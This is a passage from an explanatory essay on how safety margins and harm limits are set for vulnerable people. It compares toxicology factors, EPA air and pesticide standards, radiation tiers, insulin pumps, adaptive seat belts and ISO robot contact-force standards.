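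Differences in body size also use up some of the margin. Inspectors usually measure the field around a worker because they can't measure the power absorbed inside the body. Jeschke and colleagues calculated how much power different people would absorb in a field at the strength permitted for workers. A person 150 cm tall weighing 38 kg would absorb 0.56 W/kg, 40% over the limit, while a person 200 cm tall weighing 140 kg would absorb 0.26 W/kg.

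This flaw in the conversion from one quantity to another also shows what a margin is for. The small worker is over the limit but still absorbs only a seventh of the 4 W/kg that ICNIRP treats as harmful. If the limit had been set at the harmful level, the same error could have caused an injury.

However, a margin helps only with the harms it was designed for. Radio waves can disturb a pacemaker or heat the tissue around a metal implant, and ICNIRP's guidelines cover neither. Dividing 4 W/kg by 50 does not establish when a pacemaker will fail. European law requires employers to assess workers with implants separately, often one by one.

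### An extra factor for children

In 1996 the US Congress wrote an extra safety factor for children into law. A National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended that regulators consider an additional factor of up to ten to account for harm to the young and incomplete data. The Food Quality Protection Act made an additional factor of ten the default for pesticide residues in food. Where the usual factor is 100, this raises it to 1,000 and cuts the permitted exposure by 90%.

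The EPA may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it would be safe for infants and children, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the smaller margin. In practice, the agency drops the extra factor when the required studies are complete and show either no harm to the young, before or after birth, or harm only at a well-defined dose.

The EPA has usually reduced or dropped the tenfold factor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the EPA's decisions on 412 pesticides between 1996 and 2012. It found that the agency had used no extra factor for 61% of them, a threefold factor for 14%, the full tenfold factor for 22%, and up to a thirtyfold factor for 3%.

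Later counts are similar. For the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, Naidenko (2020) examined assessments of 59 pesticides in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*. She found an extra factor in only 5 of 41 assessments of long-term exposure through food for pesticides other than organophosphates, a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system. Eleven of the 12 organophosphates had the full tenfold factor. The exception was chlorpyrifos, the most heavily used of them, for which the EPA reversed its decision in 2017. Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont reviewed more than 700 decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found the tenfold factor in 15%, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children’s Health*.

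These percentages alone don't show that children were left unprotected. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains that the starting dose can come from studies of young animals. If it does, the ordinary factors already apply to the young, and another factor of 10 would account for their sensitivity twice.

The EPA's record is weaker on explaining its decisions. In 2011 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not justified a threefold factor in part of its assessment of the insecticide dichlorvos. EPA (2012) kept the threefold factor and wrote a longer justification, in which it admitted that the earlier one had been "less than transparent". Also in 2011, the EPA's children's health office learned from outsiders that the pesticide office was considering dropping the tenfold factor for chlorpyrifos.

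When the EPA added a children's factor for long-term exposure, Naidenko found that it cited gaps in the data, such as a missing study or an experiment in which every dose tested caused harm. The factor therefore serves mainly to make limits stricter when data are missing. That is narrower than a promise to give children ten times the protection of adults, but it gives manufacturers a good reason to pay for the missing studies.

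### Protecting a group, but not its most sensitive member

The Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", but it does not specify a fixed safety factor. The EPA (2024) interprets this protection as covering sensitive groups, such as children, older adults and people with asthma or heart disease.

The Senate committee that drafted the 1970 law named people with asthma and emphysema as examples of those the standards must protect, but it wrote that the agency should look at a representative sample of the sensitive group rather than a single person in it. The law therefore protects people with asthma as a group, but it doesn't guarantee that the person with the worst asthma in the country can breathe safely everywhere.

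The leading example of a safety margin for the most vulnerable is the EPA's 1978 standard for lead in air, which used children aged one to five as the sensitive group. The EPA treated 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child and aimed to keep 99.5% of young children below it, which could still leave five in every 1,000 above it.

Because blood lead varies from child to child, the average had to be about 15 to keep 99.5% of children below 30. Food, dust and other sources accounted for 12, which left 3 for the air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 to a child's blood, so the agency set the standard at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

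The lead industry sued, arguing that the change in the blood at 30 micrograms, an early sign that lead is disrupting haemoglobin production, was not clearly harmful. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980). The judges wrote that Congress had wanted the agency to err on the side of caution, and that a margin of safety exists to cover harms that research has not yet found or that doctors still dispute. They also ruled that the EPA may not consider cost when setting a standard, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

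The margin was less than a factor of two, which is small by toxicologists' standards. The agency believed that anaemia began at 40 micrograms and damage to the nervous system at 50. Researchers later found that lead harms children's intelligence at much lower levels, and in 2008 the EPA cut the standard to a tenth of its previous level. A margin that looks excessive when a standard is new may therefore disappear within a few decades. A House committee had already noted in 1977 that many margins had turned out to be very small or nonexistent.

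Courts have also had to decide how many vulnerable people must be affected before a harm counts as a public health problem. In *American Lung Association v. EPA* (1998), the same appeals court considered short bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can set off asthma attacks. The EPA had estimated that these bursts would affect many thousands of people with asthma, but declined to set a short-term standard. The judges sent the decision back because the agency hadn't explained why harm on that scale wasn't a public health problem. In 2010 the EPA adopted a one-hour standard.

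The principle still has opponents. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under President Trump, the agency asked an appeals court to strike down the rule, partly because the previous leadership had not considered the costs to business. A three-judge panel unanimously refused in June 2026, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*.

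In legal practice, then, a margin for the vulnerable can look much like a population limit. The lead standard used a percentile, as the robot contact limits do. But the EPA applied it to the most sensitive group it could identify, chose a percentile that covered nearly all of that group, and set the limit below the level at which it believed serious harm began.

### When nobody knows how much protection the factors give

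Critics object that multiplying several rough factors gives a limit whose level of protection nobody can state. The noise limit described earlier comes with an estimate that 8% of workers will suffer hearing damage, but the reference dose for toluene has no such estimate. It might fail to protect one person in a million, or one in a hundred.

Martin and colleagues agree that the level is unknown, but they reject the common belief that it must be very high. They argue that the factors were meant to be adequate and were never meant to cover the true worst case. The starting dose isn't always harmless either, because a small experiment can miss the harm. A dose that harms one in five rats has about a one-in-ten chance of harming none in a group of ten.

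How often stacked safety factors are enough depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that a factor of 10 for the step from rats to people is enough in 95% of cases, and so is a factor of 10 for differences between people. If the two are independent, both follow log-normal curves, and the typical person is exactly as sensitive as the rat, then together they are enough in 99% of cases, because unusually sensitive people are rarely exposed to a chemical that is also unusually toxic to humans. A third factor of the same kind raises the figure to 99.8%. This is why some people call stacked factors excessive.

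But if the typical person is four times as sensitive as the rat and nothing else changes, the share left unprotected by the original pair rises from one in a hundred to about one in twenty. For most chemicals, nobody can check that assumption about sensitivity.

The final figure is unknown, but that is a poor reason to drop the margin. A committee can state a percentile only for the kind of people it has tested. The robot experiments tested healthy volunteers, so for everyone else the committee has to choose between a rough allowance and none.

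The objection does justify more openness about how safety margins are set. Regulators can state their target. The toxicologist Dale Hattis and colleagues proposed that a reference dose should harm fewer than one person in 100,000, with 95% confidence, or fewer than one in 1,000 within a sensitive group. Martin and colleagues report that no law sets such a figure. Regulators can also replace fixed factors with measured distributions where the data exist, as the probabilistic method described earlier does. Where the data don't exist, they can publish the starting point and each factor separately, so that others can see which parts are measured and which are guesses.

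### A margin for a robot

A robot's contact limit could also be divided by 10. ISO's limit for a brief blow to the back of the hand would fall from 280 N to 28 N. If the hand can move freely, the permitted speed for the arm in the earlier example, with an effective mass of 10 kg, would fall from 1.36 m/s to 0.14 m/s. A one-metre reach would then take about seven seconds instead of less than one.

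Most of this margin corrects for a high starting point, so it is less generous than it looks. A reference dose starts from a level at which animals showed little or no harm, whereas 280 N would hurt about four in five healthy adults, according to the Magdeburg curve. The most sensitive volunteer felt pain at 46 N, so reaching that person's threshold takes a factor of about six. That leaves a factor of only 1.6 for everyone who was too frail to take part.

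Starting from the 46 N and dividing it by a safety factor would be closer to the toxicologists' method. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. It doesn't need to cover differences between animals and people, because the volunteers were human. The body doesn't absorb or break down a blow as it does a chemical, so one could argue for using only 3.2, the part of the human factor that covers how strongly the body responds. A more cautious committee might keep the full 10. Both numbers come from toxicology, and nobody has tested whether they suit bruises or pain.

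| Starting force | Divide by | Limit | Speed if the hand can move | Speed if the hand is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 N (ISO limit, brief contact) | 1 | 280 N | 136 cm/s | 32 cm/s |
| 280 N (ISO limit, brief contact) | 10 | 28 N | 14 cm/s | 3 cm/s |
| 46 N (most sensitive volunteer) | 3.2 | 14 N | 7 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 46 N (most sensitive volunteer) | 10 | 4.6 N | 2 cm/s | 0.5 cm/s |

At the speeds in the last two rows, this arm would be useless for most jobs. A supporter of the margin could reply that the arm should be redesigned. In the collision model, padding that cuts the contact stiffness to a quarter doubles the permitted speed. A lighter arm helps a great deal when a hand is trapped. Congress took the same approach to polluters in 1970, when it set air standards that industry could not yet meet in order to force companies to develop cleaner technology.

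Padding can't make every task workable, though. A margin against pain on the hand also doesn't prevent falls, because the force needed to knock someone over depends on their balance and how long the push lasts, and pain tests measure neither. To protect people who fall easily, the designers would need a separate limit for pushes, based on balance tests and with its own safety factor.

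## The case for limits fitted to the individual

A worst-case margin slows a robot around everybody because a few people need it to be slow, whereas a personal limit would slow it only when one of those people is present. In principle, a robot that can sense who is nearby and adjust to them can move gently around a child and at full speed around an athlete.

Fitting limits to the individual can save a lot of time. Suppose a robot must work at half speed to be safe for frail people, who are nearby during one job in twenty. Applying that limit to every job doubles the total time, while applying it only when frail people are nearby adds 5%. If the robot must instead slow to a tenth of its normal speed, the single limit makes the work take ten times as long, and the fitted limit adds 45%.

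A personal limit can also spread protection more evenly. Under a common limit, such as the 110 N proposed for the upper arm, the same force poses more risk to some people than to others. A personal limit would adjust the permitted force so that everyone faces the same risk.

An engineer can fit a limit to a person by adjusting it for a known trait, measuring the person once, or updating the limit as the person responds.

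### Adjusting for a known trait

The Magdeburg researchers added sex to their formula for the force at which a share q of people feel pain:

F = exp(β₀ + β₁ · x) · (q / (1 − q))^α

Here x is the share of men in the group, from 0 (all women) to 1 (all men). β₀ sets the middle of the women's curve, and β₁ is the distance from there to the middle of the men's curve. For a blunt blow to the muscle at the top of the arm, β₀ is 4.19, β₁ is 0.52 and α is 0.23. Going from all women to all men therefore multiplies every force by exp(0.52), or about 1.7.

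| Group | 5% feel pain | 50% feel pain | 75% feel pain | 95% feel pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 34 N | 66 N | 85 N | 130 N |
| All men | 56 N | 111 N | 143 N | 219 N |

At the 75th percentile, the limit rises from 85 N to 143 N, and the permitted speed rises in the same proportion. The researchers meant x to describe a workforce, but a robot with data on the sex of the one person beside it could set x to 0 or 1.

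Fitting limits by sex would still be crude. The typical man's pain threshold is 1.7 times the typical woman's, but among women the force that hurts 95% is almost four times the force that hurts 5%. About one man in eleven feels pain at a lower force than the typical woman does, and a limit fitted by sex would expose him to harder blows than a limit for a mixed group. The adjustment would do nothing for the forehead and the back of the hand, where men and women did not clearly differ.

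The right adjustment also depends on which harm the limit is meant to prevent. Among 90 Korean men tested for pain in collisions with a robot, those under 30 had thresholds 3% to 33% lower than the older men. A robot fitted to prevent pain might therefore slow down for younger people, while one fitted to prevent fractures should slow down for older people, whose bones break more easily.

### Measuring the person

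Measuring a person's threshold directly avoids guessing it from traits, but the measurement is useful only if the threshold stays much the same from day to day. Force thresholds seem to be stable, since real differences between people accounted for at least 92% of the variation in the Mainz retests. The Magdeburg researchers couldn't run repeat sessions, but they cite other work in which a person's threshold varied much less between sessions than thresholds differed between people.

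A rough calculation shows how much this stability helps, assuming the 92% holds for the women's upper-arm curve. A woman's threshold on a later day will differ somewhat from her reading, because both include some day-to-day variation. Setting each woman's limit about a quarter below her reading would allow for this and keep about 95% of women free of pain. A woman with a typical threshold of 66 N would have a limit of 50 N. A common limit that protected 95% of women would be 34 N, so the individual limit would let the robot work about 50% faster beside her at the same level of protection. A woman whose reading was 30 N would have a limit of 23 N, while the common limit of 34 N would probably hurt her.

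The advantage disappears if the readings are unreliable. If real differences accounted for only 19% of the variation, as in the worst of the Mainz pressure readings, the personal limit would have to be almost 60% below the reading. The typical woman would get 28 N, which is worse than the common limit. In this simple model, a single reading beats the common limit only when more than half of the variation comes from real differences between people. (An engineer could do better with poor readings by averaging several, or by blending them with the group's curve.)

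Measurement also has practical drawbacks. To find a worker's pain threshold, someone has to cause the worker pain at each part of the body the robot might touch. Nobody can test fracture thresholds this way, so an engineer would have to go back to traits, or to indirect measurements such as a bone scan.

### Insulin pumps that adjust to one patient

Automated insulin delivery systems are physical AI systems that already fit their output to one person and keep updating that fit. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and the amount they need varies from person to person and hour to hour. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe shortage can kill within days.

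An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that connects them. Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, is a typical example. The user enters their weight and usual daily insulin, and a doctor helps choose the starting settings. The sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and the algorithm predicts glucose half an hour ahead. In its standard mode, it reduces the background flow of insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. Above 180, it can add a larger dose. Each dose affects later readings, which the algorithm uses to set the next dose. Users still have to tell the system about meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to catch the rise in glucose after eating.

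Several safeguards limit what the algorithm can do. It can add a larger dose only once an hour, and it gives only 60% of the amount it calculates. If the sensor signal is lost for too long, the pump goes back to the rate in the patient's settings. Although the dose is fitted to each patient, the glucose levels at which the pump reduces or stops insulin are the same for a toddler and a grandfather.

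The trials are encouraging. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials in children, describes a 13-week test of the Control-IQ system in 102 children aged two to five. The share of the day spent in the target glucose range rose from 57% to 69% with the system and from 55% to 56% with ordinary care. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so access to glucose readings alone can't explain the difference.

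In a larger trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, researchers at 32 centres followed people aged 2 to 80 for six months. Among those whose glucose had been well controlled, the pump group spent about 70 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than the injection group, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Among those with poor control, the pump lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 points more than injections did. Some of the people on injections had no continuous sensor, so the fitting may not account for all of the improvement.

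People with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, also seem to benefit. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time at normal glucose levels, or more than five hours a day. But trials in type 2 diabetes are few and often small, as *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) points out.

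One small trial is especially relevant to vulnerable people. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes how 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68, each spent 20 days on a fully automated system and 20 days on ordinary insulin treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the system and 38% without it. The total daily dose of insulin did not differ, so the benefit apparently came from better timing. The one episode of dangerously low glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm wasn't running, so a fitted system also needs a safe state to fall back on.

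Time in range also varied less between patients with automation. In the dialysis trial, its standard deviation was 12.5 points with automation and 20.5 without it. Among the young children on Control-IQ, it fell from 18 points to 11, while under ordinary care it fell only from 15 to 13. Supporters of personal limits hope for this pattern, in which different doses lead to more equal results.

A robot arm can't easily learn one person's limits from experience the way an insulin pump can. The pump has one known user and can correct a slightly wrong dose five minutes later, but a blow from a robot arm is over in a fraction of a second, too quickly to correct. To learn a worker's pain threshold from experience, the robot would have to hurt the worker for each data point.

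### Seat belts that adjust to the body

Car restraints are a closer comparison for robots, because they have to work the first time. In a crash, a modern belt first tightens, then lets out webbing at a controlled force so that the chest slows down more gently. A person of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and a belt that pulls with force F over a distance d absorbs F · d. If the belt absorbed all of this energy, someone weighing 100 kg would need twice the force to stop from the same speed in the same distance as someone weighing 50 kg. A force suited to the heavier person could break the lighter one's ribs, while a force suited to the lighter person could let the heavier one travel too far forward and hit their head.

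No single force setting for a seat belt is cautious for everybody. Lowering a robot's force always protects more people, but lowering a belt's force protects some people and endangers others. The same is true of lowering an insulin dose. In such cases, designers can't protect everyone by setting the limit for the most vulnerable person, so the argument for fitting limits to the individual is much stronger.

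Volvo Cars has introduced what it calls a multi-adaptive safety belt in the EX60, an electric car. Sensors inside and outside the car estimate the occupant's height, weight, body shape and seating position, and the direction and speed of the crash. The car then selects one of 11 load settings, up from three in earlier belts. In the company's example, a larger person in a serious crash gets a higher belt load to protect the head, and a smaller person in a milder crash gets a lower one to protect the ribs. Only the two front seats have the belt.

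All of this comes from Volvo. *Neuvorstellung Volvo EX60* (Hofbauer, 2026) gives September 2026 as the start of deliveries, so no one can yet tell from real crashes whether the belt reduces injuries. According to Auto Express, Volvo also plans a software update that will increase the settings from 11 to a number it calls "infinite". More settings may fit people better, but they are harder to check. A laboratory can crash-test 11 settings with dummies of several sizes, but with a continuous range it has to test a sample and trust the software for the settings in between.

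Independent crash research supports the complaint behind the belt, that equipment designed around one body protects other bodies less well. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 at 16 km/h with dummies of an average woman and an average man. Records of real crashes had already shown that these seats protected men's and women's necks differently. The two dummies also moved noticeably differently, and results from one poorly predicted results from the other. Most car models protect men better than women against whiplash.

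But better common design can also narrow such gaps. iMagazine's *Przez dekady testy zderzeniowe faworyzowały mężczyzn* (2026) covers a study in which Volvo compared its cars from 2010–2019 with those from the 1970s. The risk of serious injury had fallen by 79% for drivers overall and by 88% for women, which closed the gap between the sexes. If Volvo's own figures are right, the company achieved equal protection for men and women before the new belt, by studying injuries to many kinds of people and improving the car for all of them. The belt's finer fitting may still help with differences in size, age or posture that an average for each sex hides.

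### Why radiation limits still use averages

Radiation protection still relies mostly on averages, though experts in the field have had decades to consider personal limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most countries' radiation rules, measures exposure by effective dose. This measure averages over age and sex for "practical and ethical reasons", according to ICRP's *Task Group 128*.

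The practical reasons are clearest in ICRP's *Factors Governing the Individual Response of Humans to Ionising Radiation*, a draft report that the commission opened for comment in 2026. The draft reviews factors that might make one person more sensitive than another, including genes, other illnesses, smoking, alcohol and body weight. It reports robust evidence for only a few. Bouffler (2026), who chairs the group behind the draft, told a webinar that the strongest evidence is for age and sex, particularly for cancer. Risk is higher for people exposed when young and for women, though both patterns vary between types of cancer. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas.

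These findings would allow a limit adjusted for traits, but they don't support a more individual one. Some studies suggest that simple cell or genetic tests can predict who will react badly to radiotherapy, but ICRP found no clear consensus that they work, and the evidence for predicting cancer is similar. Updating a limit from a worker's responses wouldn't help either, because a cancer can take decades to appear, by which time the exposure would be long past.

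The ethical reasons against limits that differ by age or sex concern how employers would use them. Women, for example, might lose jobs in the name of protection. ICRP does, however, make one such adjustment, an additional restriction for pregnant workers. It has also asked its Task Group 128 to find situations where a more individual approach would be appropriate, focusing mainly on patients. Patients are an easier case than workers because the doctor knows who will receive the dose, and the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit.

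ICRP's caution about personal limits for radiation rests largely on the lack of a reliable test of individual sensitivity. A fairly reliable test exists for force on the upper arm, so the radiation example is only a limited warning about personal limits for robots.

### When a personal limit is looser than the common one

The hardest objection to answer is that a method for slowing a robot near frail people can also be used to speed it up near strong ones. Suppose a man's measured threshold on the upper arm is 200 N. With the same margin of about a quarter, his personal limit would be 152 N, nearly 40% above the proposed common limit of 110 N. His employer could then run the robot faster near him, and it would hit him harder in a collision.

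A worker whose limit is fitted to him might help to set it too loose. In a pain test, someone who wants to keep his job or look tough can say "stop" late, which he has no reason to do under a common limit. If a high reading earns a place on the fastest line, the test no longer measures pain alone. A looser limit is also dangerous when it is applied to the wrong person, for example when a colleague with brittle bones takes over at the same station and the robot doesn't detect the change.

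Supporters can reply that fitting should only ever tighten a limit:

permitted force = the lower of the common limit and the personal limit

Under this rule, the man with the 200 N threshold stays at 110 N, so he gains nothing by exaggerating his threshold. If the robot mistakes a frail person for a strong one, the common limit still applies. ICRP and ICNIRP already tighten limits in this way for pregnant workers. ICRP restricts their exposure, and ICNIRP applies the public's radio-wave limits to them.

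How much the rule slows the robot depends on where the common limit is set. At 110 N, the common limit is above most people's pain thresholds. A personal limit set a quarter below each person's threshold would be stricter than 110 N for about 97% of women and 76% of men. The robot would therefore slow down for most people, and most of the promised saving would be lost. Fitting limits to individuals saves the most when the common limit already suits most people and only a few need a stricter one. This is more likely when the limit is meant to prevent fractures than when it is meant to prevent the first trace of pain.

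The rule could also make a committee careless. If its members expect the robot to recognise frail people and slow down, they may accept a higher common limit than they otherwise would, leaving any frail person it fails to recognise worse off than before. The safeguard works only if the committee chooses a common limit it would accept if the robot made no adjustments for individuals.

For belts and insulin, "only tighten" has no clear meaning, because a lower belt force or a smaller dose can also injure. Both need fixed upper and lower bounds, with fitting allowed only between them. For insulin, common glucose levels and caps on extra doses partly provide these bounds. For belts, a maker could publish the lowest and highest load its software may choose for each size of occupant, and an independent laboratory could crash-test both extremes, however many settings lie between them.

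## The case for separate limits for groups and places

Most bodies that set harm limits sort people or places into a few classes and give each class a fixed limit, rather than measuring each person or using one limit for everyone. For radio waves, ICNIRP sets one limit for workers and a lower one for the public.

Tiered limits require much less of a machine than personal limits do. A robot in a care home doesn't need data on how brittle each resident's bones are, because the installer can set a care-home limit before the robot arrives. An inspector can check that limit with a force gauge. But people within a class still differ a lot, and the robot applies the same limit to all of them.

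### Radiation doses for workers, the public and the unborn

Ionising radiation, such as X-rays and the emissions from radioactive material, can cause cancer years after exposure. American regulators measure doses in rem, while most other countries use millisieverts (one rem is 10 millisieverts). The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays.

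The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials in the United States. It allows workers a radiation dose of 5 rem a year and members of the public 0.1 rem (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). US rules also set a limit for the fetus of a worker who has declared her pregnancy. European law sets different limits for the same three groups.

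| Class | US limit | EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 rem a year | 2 rem a year |
| Member of the public | 0.1 rem a year | 0.1 rem a year |
| Fetus of a worker who has declared her pregnancy | 0.5 rem over the whole pregnancy | 0.1 rem over the rest of the pregnancy |

When the commission last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a cancer caused by radiation at work would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation, according to the NRC. The commission assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, which some scientists dispute. On that assumption, any limit above zero leaves some risk, so the commission has to decide how much risk each class should bear.

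A comparison with other jobs can't justify a dose to people who aren't at work. The public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation and have more years in which a cancer can develop. Members of the public receive no wage for the risk, no training and no personal dose meter, and their exposure can last from birth to death. Someone who received the full public dose every year for 80 years would accumulate 8 rem, which is less than a worker is allowed to receive in two years.

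The fetal limit is lower than the worker limit because a fetus is more sensitive than an adult and did not agree to the work. The US fetal limit is a compromise, at a tenth of the mother's annual limit but five times the annual limit for a member of the public. European law treats the fetus much like a member of the public.

As with radio waves, these classes reflect consent and control as much as biology. Taking a job at a power station doesn't make a woman less vulnerable to radiation. The higher limit for workers is easier to defend because employers must train those expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem.

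A change the NRC proposed in July 2026 would take this reasoning further by allowing a person who agrees to care for a patient treated with radioactive material to receive up to 5 rem for each course of treatment. At present, carers need an exemption, which by default allows up to 2 rem. A father nursing his daughter through treatment could then receive fifty times the annual limit for the public, because he understands the risk and has chosen to accept it.

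### When protection depends on telling the employer

In the United States, the fetal limit applies only after the woman tells her employer in writing that she is pregnant and gives an estimated date of conception. She doesn't have to do so, and she can withdraw the declaration later.

A good reason to let a pregnant worker choose whether to declare her pregnancy under radiation rules is that she could lose work if she had to declare it. Women have lost work over exposure limits before. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a battery maker had illegally discriminated by sex when it barred women who could become pregnant from jobs with high lead exposure.

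But if a woman stays silent, the only limit protecting the fetus is her own. Even a prompt declaration can come too late. A woman exposed evenly at the full worker limit receives about 0.1 rem a week. Six weeks after conception, when some women don't yet know they are pregnant, she would have received almost 0.6 rem. If the fetus received the same dose, it would already be over its limit for the entire pregnancy. The rules then allow only another 0.05 rem, but they can't undo the earlier exposure. (Most workers receive far less than the limit, so this is an extreme case.)

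A home robot would face the same problem with frail people who keep a condition private or have no diagnosis. A class with stricter limits protects only the people someone has placed in it, so the ordinary limit also has to be tolerable for frail people outside it.

### Staying below the limit

For about 50 years, American operators have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as well as within the tiered limits. A power station that could cheaply halve its workers' doses has to do so even if those doses are already within the limit.

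The NRC's proposal would drop this duty but keep the same dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). The commission considers ALARA too subjective and wants to replace it with fixed thresholds that trigger more protection as doses approach the limit. Its draft guidance would let operators weigh the cost of a measure against the dose it avoids. One example values each rem avoided for one person at $5,200. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) asked whether doses would gradually rise towards the limits. The commission took comments until the end of August 2026 and expected to finish the rule within months.

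The same question matters more for robots, because software that plans the fastest safe movement will use all the speed it is allowed. A dose limit may be acceptable when workers rarely approach it, even if that dose would be too high for everyone to receive every year. A robot's designers should therefore assume it will work at the limit all day when they choose each tier, or add a separate instruction to slow down when speed gains little.

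Exceptions can also make the classes less distinct. The proposal would let some workers receive twice the annual limit in one year if they stay within 25 rem over five years. According to Kriha and colleagues, it would also let operators apply for higher public limits case by case and would remove the current ceiling of 0.5 rem a year on such requests. If exceptions become routine, people living nearby can no longer tell from the published limit how much radiation they may receive.

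### Robot standards for different places

ISO's robot standards also have tiers, based mainly on place. The contact limits described earlier belong to ISO 10218, which applies to industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and hazards when "the public or non-working adults have access". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), which covers the robot before anyone installs it, has similar exclusions and also excludes access by people of "all ages". A company that puts an industrial arm in a shop and quotes its factory force limits is therefore using those limits outside their scope.

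| Standard | Robots | Where people may meet them | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial arms and the applications built around them | Workplaces closed to the public | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Homes and public buildings | Published in 2014, with a revision awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft |

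ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the standard for robots used among the public. It covers mobile servants, which fetch and carry, physical assistants, such as a powered suit that helps someone walk, and person carriers. It requires manufacturers to make the design as safe as possible, add protective measures and give users proper instructions. The British Standards Institution's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* gives the example of a person carrier that should check that its passenger is properly seated before it moves.

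In a companion document on test methods, ISO leaves the manufacturer to choose the tests and their settings based on a risk assessment. Two companies could therefore test similar robots against different forces and both follow the standard.

The revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those used commercially. A draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), drops the clauses on person carriers, adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and includes a detailed chapter on wearable robots. It excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h. By June 2026 a final version was awaiting formal approval.

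The draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact and force control, but it defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, without giving a value in newtons. A footnote warns that the data on body dimensions and walking speeds toward a machine in two older machinery standards may not suit elderly people and children. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the revision sets no limits and proposes no testing methods, which the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee considers a problem.

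None of the three standards appears to give a contact limit for children or frail people. ISO 10218 gives numerical limits but excludes places where children may be, while ISO 13482 covers those places but lets the manufacturer set the limits. This may change, because ISO has a working group on biomechanical data for contact between people and robots, and another group is drafting common rules for industrial and service robots.

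### Humanoids

Designers of humanoid robots can't rely on the usual emergency stop, which cuts the power. Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safer, but a two-legged robot without power may fall over, possibly onto a child standing beside it.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to cover such machines. ISO explained that the project was proposed because ISO 10218 did not cover the risks of a robot that moves around and ISO 13482 did not cover factories. The new standard would fill this gap for industrial sites only. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before the middle of 2028.

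A humanoid sold for the home would instead come under ISO 13482. The draft revision has clauses on robots that tip over while moving, carrying loads or after a collision. But in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook active balance and untrained users, both of which are involved with a home humanoid.

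Without a published numerical limit, people inside companies argue over what is safe enough, and outsiders rarely hear about it. One such dispute became public in November 2025, when Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegations that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He also alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could*).

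KM Journal reported that a Figure AI spokesperson called the allegations false and said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. He has asked for a jury trial, and news outlets had not widely reported any outcome by early December 2026. The case is therefore no evidence that the robots are dangerous. But even a jury that heard every detail would have no agreed contact limit for humanoids in homes to compare the robot with.

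### What European law requires

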